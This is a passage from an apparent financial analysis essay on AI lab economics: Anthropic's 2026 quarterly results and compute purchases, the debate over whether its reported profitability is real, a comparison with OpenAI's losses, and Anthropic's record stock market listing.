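In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.4 billion and the compute bill by $4.3 billion. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. The $5 billion was rent for capacity that served customers or trained models, and it made up half of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it a "charge", which makes it sound like a one-off, but only the premium over the usual price was an extra cost. If short-term compute cost 40%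 more than usual, the premium was about $1.4 billion, and if it cost twice as much, $2.5 billion. Without the premium, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion, even after the donation charge.

Deutscher reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic would therefore have ordered much of its compute for September 2026 between March and September 2025, when its quarterly revenue was between about $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion. Those orders were unsurprisingly too small for a quarter with $17 billion of revenue.

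In Amodei's model, a lab can correct such a mistake only by taking compute from research. His example can be extended to let the lab rent more compute at short notice. The lab has signed for $100 billion of compute and expects $150 billion of revenue, but customers want to spend $210 billion.

| What the lab does | Revenue ($bn) | Training, at usual prices ($bn) | Profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
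| Turns the extra customers away | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Takes compute from training | 210 | 30 | 110 |
| Rents more at the usual price | 210 | 50 | 90 |
| Rents more at twice the usual price | 210 | 50 | 70 |

Even at twice the usual price, renting leaves the lab with more profit than it planned, so expensive compute alone doesn't turn unexpectedly strong demand into a loss. But if the lab rents the extra capacity and the customers don't come, its profit would fall to $10 billion, given $150 billion of revenue and $40 billion of emergency rent.

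Something like this may have happened to Anthropic on a smaller scale. It signed with SpaceX in the spring, when its revenue was more than doubling each quarter. By the time it was paying the full price, growth had slowed to 47%. Anthropic could have underestimated demand when it signed its long contracts in 2025, then overestimated it when it rented more capacity in 2026. But it may also have wanted the capacity for research, as Dylan Patel inferred from its growing fleet, in which case the lower profit was partly a choice. Anthropic would have to publish its training share to settle this.

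### The results against the interview

Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of the year, so it needed an operating profit of more than $1.26 billion in the fourth quarter to make one for the full year.

Anthropic seems able to make up its earlier loss in the fourth quarter. Sacra estimates that its run-rate revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. If sales stayed at that rate, fourth-quarter revenue would be $20 billion, and a margin of just over 6% would cover the loss. Another large donation charge could prevent this. So could the listing, because companies that go public often record a large one-off cost for shares they had promised to staff. Anthropic will almost certainly have a very large net loss for the year but an adjusted profit, because it had already made about $4.1 billion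 on that measure.

Anthropic has therefore done much better than the plan Patel objected to, which projected no full-year profit before 2028. The projections Futurum Group describes also had gross margins rising from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028. Outside estimates put the margin on inference at around 77% by the third quarter of 2026, though the two figures may not count the same costs. The same projections put 2028 cash flow at $17 billion, and Anthropic generated $6.6 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026.

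Amodei's claim of tenfold growth also holds up. The figures he gave Patel were run-rates, but recorded revenue grew at about the same pace. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-assisted analysis of the prospectus, lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, which is growth of 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. If fourth-quarter revenue is $20 billion, the total for 2026 would be about $53 billion, another 11.6-fold increase. Amodei had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat.

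Growth slowed during the year. To grow tenfold in a year, revenue has to rise 78% each quarter. It rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, the latter equivalent to 4.6-fold growth a year. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) considers the reason for this slowdown the biggest open question about the company. He writes that Anthropic could struggle to pay for the compute it has ordered if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

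One quarter of slower growth is weak evidence of market saturation. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 76% in the third quarter of 2025 to 48% in the fourth, then rose to 132% in the next quarter. These rates are calculated from second-quarter 2025 revenue of $787 million, reported in documents described by Fortune (2026), and from later quarterly figures derived from the totals in Anthropic's filings.

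Sacra estimates that the run-rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or 23% in about three months. At that pace, revenue would grow about 2.3-fold in a year. Much of the third quarter's 47% growth must have come from increases that had already happened by July. If Sacra's estimates are roughly right, growth had not yet recovered by the end of October.

### Whether the profit is real

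Ed Zitron, a writer who has long argued that AI companies' finances do not add up, made the best-known case against Anthropic's profit in May, before the company had published any accounts. *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Zitron, 2026) responded to a leaked forecast of a $559 million operating profit for the second quarter, which excluded pay in shares. Zitron called the result "a shiatsu-grade massaging of the numbers", arguing that accounting rules do not define the measure and that Anthropic had chosen a quarter in which SpaceX was charging it a reduced fee.

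Paying staff in shares is a real cost, because they would otherwise want more cash and each new issue of shares leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's adjustments came to $2.3 billion, or 14% of revenue, and turned a loss into a profit. The adjusted figure therefore doesn't show whether the company can cover all its costs.

But Anthropic did better in the second quarter than the forecast Zitron attacked. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected to spend 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute but spent 48. Adjusted operating income was about $2.2 billion, roughly four times the forecast. After share-based pay, operating profit was $974 million. Both profit figures are after training costs, the expense Patel had asked Amodei about.

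The SpaceX discount is a more serious objection. The full price was $1.25 billion a month, or $2.5 billion for May and June. If Anthropic had received all the capacity in those months at more than 39% off, the discount alone would account for the whole second-quarter operating profit. But SpaceX charged less while it was still bringing the capacity online, so Anthropic was presumably paying less partly because it was getting fewer chips, and that part of the reduction would not distort the result.

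The third quarter is a fair test because Anthropic paid full price then. Zitron expected the profit to disappear, and Anthropic did report an operating loss, but without the donation charge it would have made about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter. Zitron also claimed that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue. Compute costs did rise faster than revenue in the third quarter, but Anthropic still earned 2.5 times as much per dollar of compute as it had at the end of 2025. The discount may have made the second quarter look better, but it cannot explain an improvement of that size.

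Zitron also doubted the revenue figures. In March, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, had told a court under oath that the company had brought in more than $5 billion in revenue to date. Zitron could not reconcile this with press reports of $4.5 billion in 2025 alone and the much higher run-rates Anthropic was announcing. The prospectus explains most of the discrepancy. Its sales figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 add up to $5.01 billion, so Rao seems to have counted only completed years. The run-rates were higher because sales were growing fast.

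Zitron also guessed that Anthropic might be counting customers' advance payments as revenue immediately. Accounting rules don't allow that, and the filed results have to follow them. He also guessed that Anthropic had cut back on training to serve customers, which Amodei had told Patel a lab does when demand is unexpectedly strong. If so, the profit would be real, but Anthropic would have slowed progress on its next models.

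Some of Anthropic's revenue may be less secure than it looks. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for customers. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those months came from customers who turned out to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss. If it had turned those customers away from the start, the loss could have been more than twice as large, depending on what it did with the spare compute.

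Mowshowitz replied to the sceptics in October that Anthropic is profitable, citing its positive cash flow and the revalued notes. That slightly overstates the accounts, which still show an operating loss for the year. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it expected its losses to continue as it spends more. But it has been modestly profitable since April on a measure that counts pay in shares but excludes the donations.

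### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but Zitron (2026) obtained its audited results for 2024 and 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified, and reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| $bn | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
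| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The eightfold increase in Zitron's title refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.5 billion. This figure, like Anthropic's, depends heavily on revalued financing, which cost OpenAI $41.55 billion on paper in the year it became a for-profit company. OpenAI's operating loss rose 2.4-fold and its revenue rose 3.5-fold.

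Amodei's formula for a lab's profit works on these accounts if C is all research and development spending, including staff. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024 and had $5.57 billion left in 2025 after the cost of revenue, so k was about 0.7. Its research spending grew by a factor, g, of about 2.5. The formula gives a loss of about $14 billion, and adding marketing and administration brings it to $21 billion. Unlike the models in Amodei's example, OpenAI's did not earn enough in 2025, after the cost of revenue, to cover the previous year's research.

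Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 assumed a gross margin of 33% and $15 billion of research spending in 2025, while OpenAI's audited accounts show 43% and $19.18 billion. Using the audited figures in the same method, GPT-5 would have earned about $2.6 billion after the cost of serving customers and cost about $6.7 billion to develop. The higher margin and higher research spending nearly cancel out, so k is still about 0.4. However, the 43% margin may be too high, because OpenAI put $527 million of its payments to Microsoft under sales and marketing, which suggests that some of the cost of serving free users could be there too.

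OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. If those two amounts were all for compute, research accounted for about 64% of them, well above the 49% in Epoch AI's estimates for the whole company. Both figures could be right if OpenAI used other suppliers mainly to serve customers.

Amodei told Patel that a loss means a lab overestimated demand. OpenAI beat its own revenue target in 2025 but still lost $21 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It must have planned a large loss that year, and its forecasts imply that it plans losses in later years too. Amodei's rule applies to a lab that intends to make a profit if its forecast comes true, and OpenAI did not intend to make one in 2025.

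OpenAI's 2026 figures come from leaked reports to investors and leave out pay in shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* (2026) covers the first quarter, and press summaries of a *Wall Street Journal* report in November cover the other two quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Adjusted operating loss ($bn) | Loss per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 7.0 | $1.22 |
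| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | $1.09 |

One of those summaries, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), puts pay in shares at another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. The company's president, Greg Brockman, says sales to businesses doubled in the quarter and now bring in more than half of revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue figures deserve some caution. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the company gave a figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

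The contrast with Anthropic is recent. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.76 for each dollar of revenue, slightly worse than OpenAI's $1.60. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was profitable on an adjusted basis, and its result was about $13.4 billion better than OpenAI's. Roughly half of that gap came from higher revenue. The other half came from lower spending, about $6.5 billion less than OpenAI's, which fits Amodei's description of a company that buys compute more cautiously.

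### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Two days earlier, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, about 3% of them from existing holders. Demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

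Public shareholders have little say over how much Anthropic spends on training. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Dwarkesh Patel had wondered how investors would react if a listed lab gave up sales to do more research. Anthropic's investors could respond by selling their shares, but they could not outvote the founders.

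Anthropic would have to grow a lot to justify a valuation of $1.75 trillion. If investors want annual profit equal to 4% of that, it would have to earn $70 billion a year. In Amodei's one-year model, profit is a third of revenue, so Anthropic would need annual revenue of $210 billion, about three times its third-quarter pace. At the adjusted margin it reported for that quarter, it would need about $470 billion, or seven times that pace.
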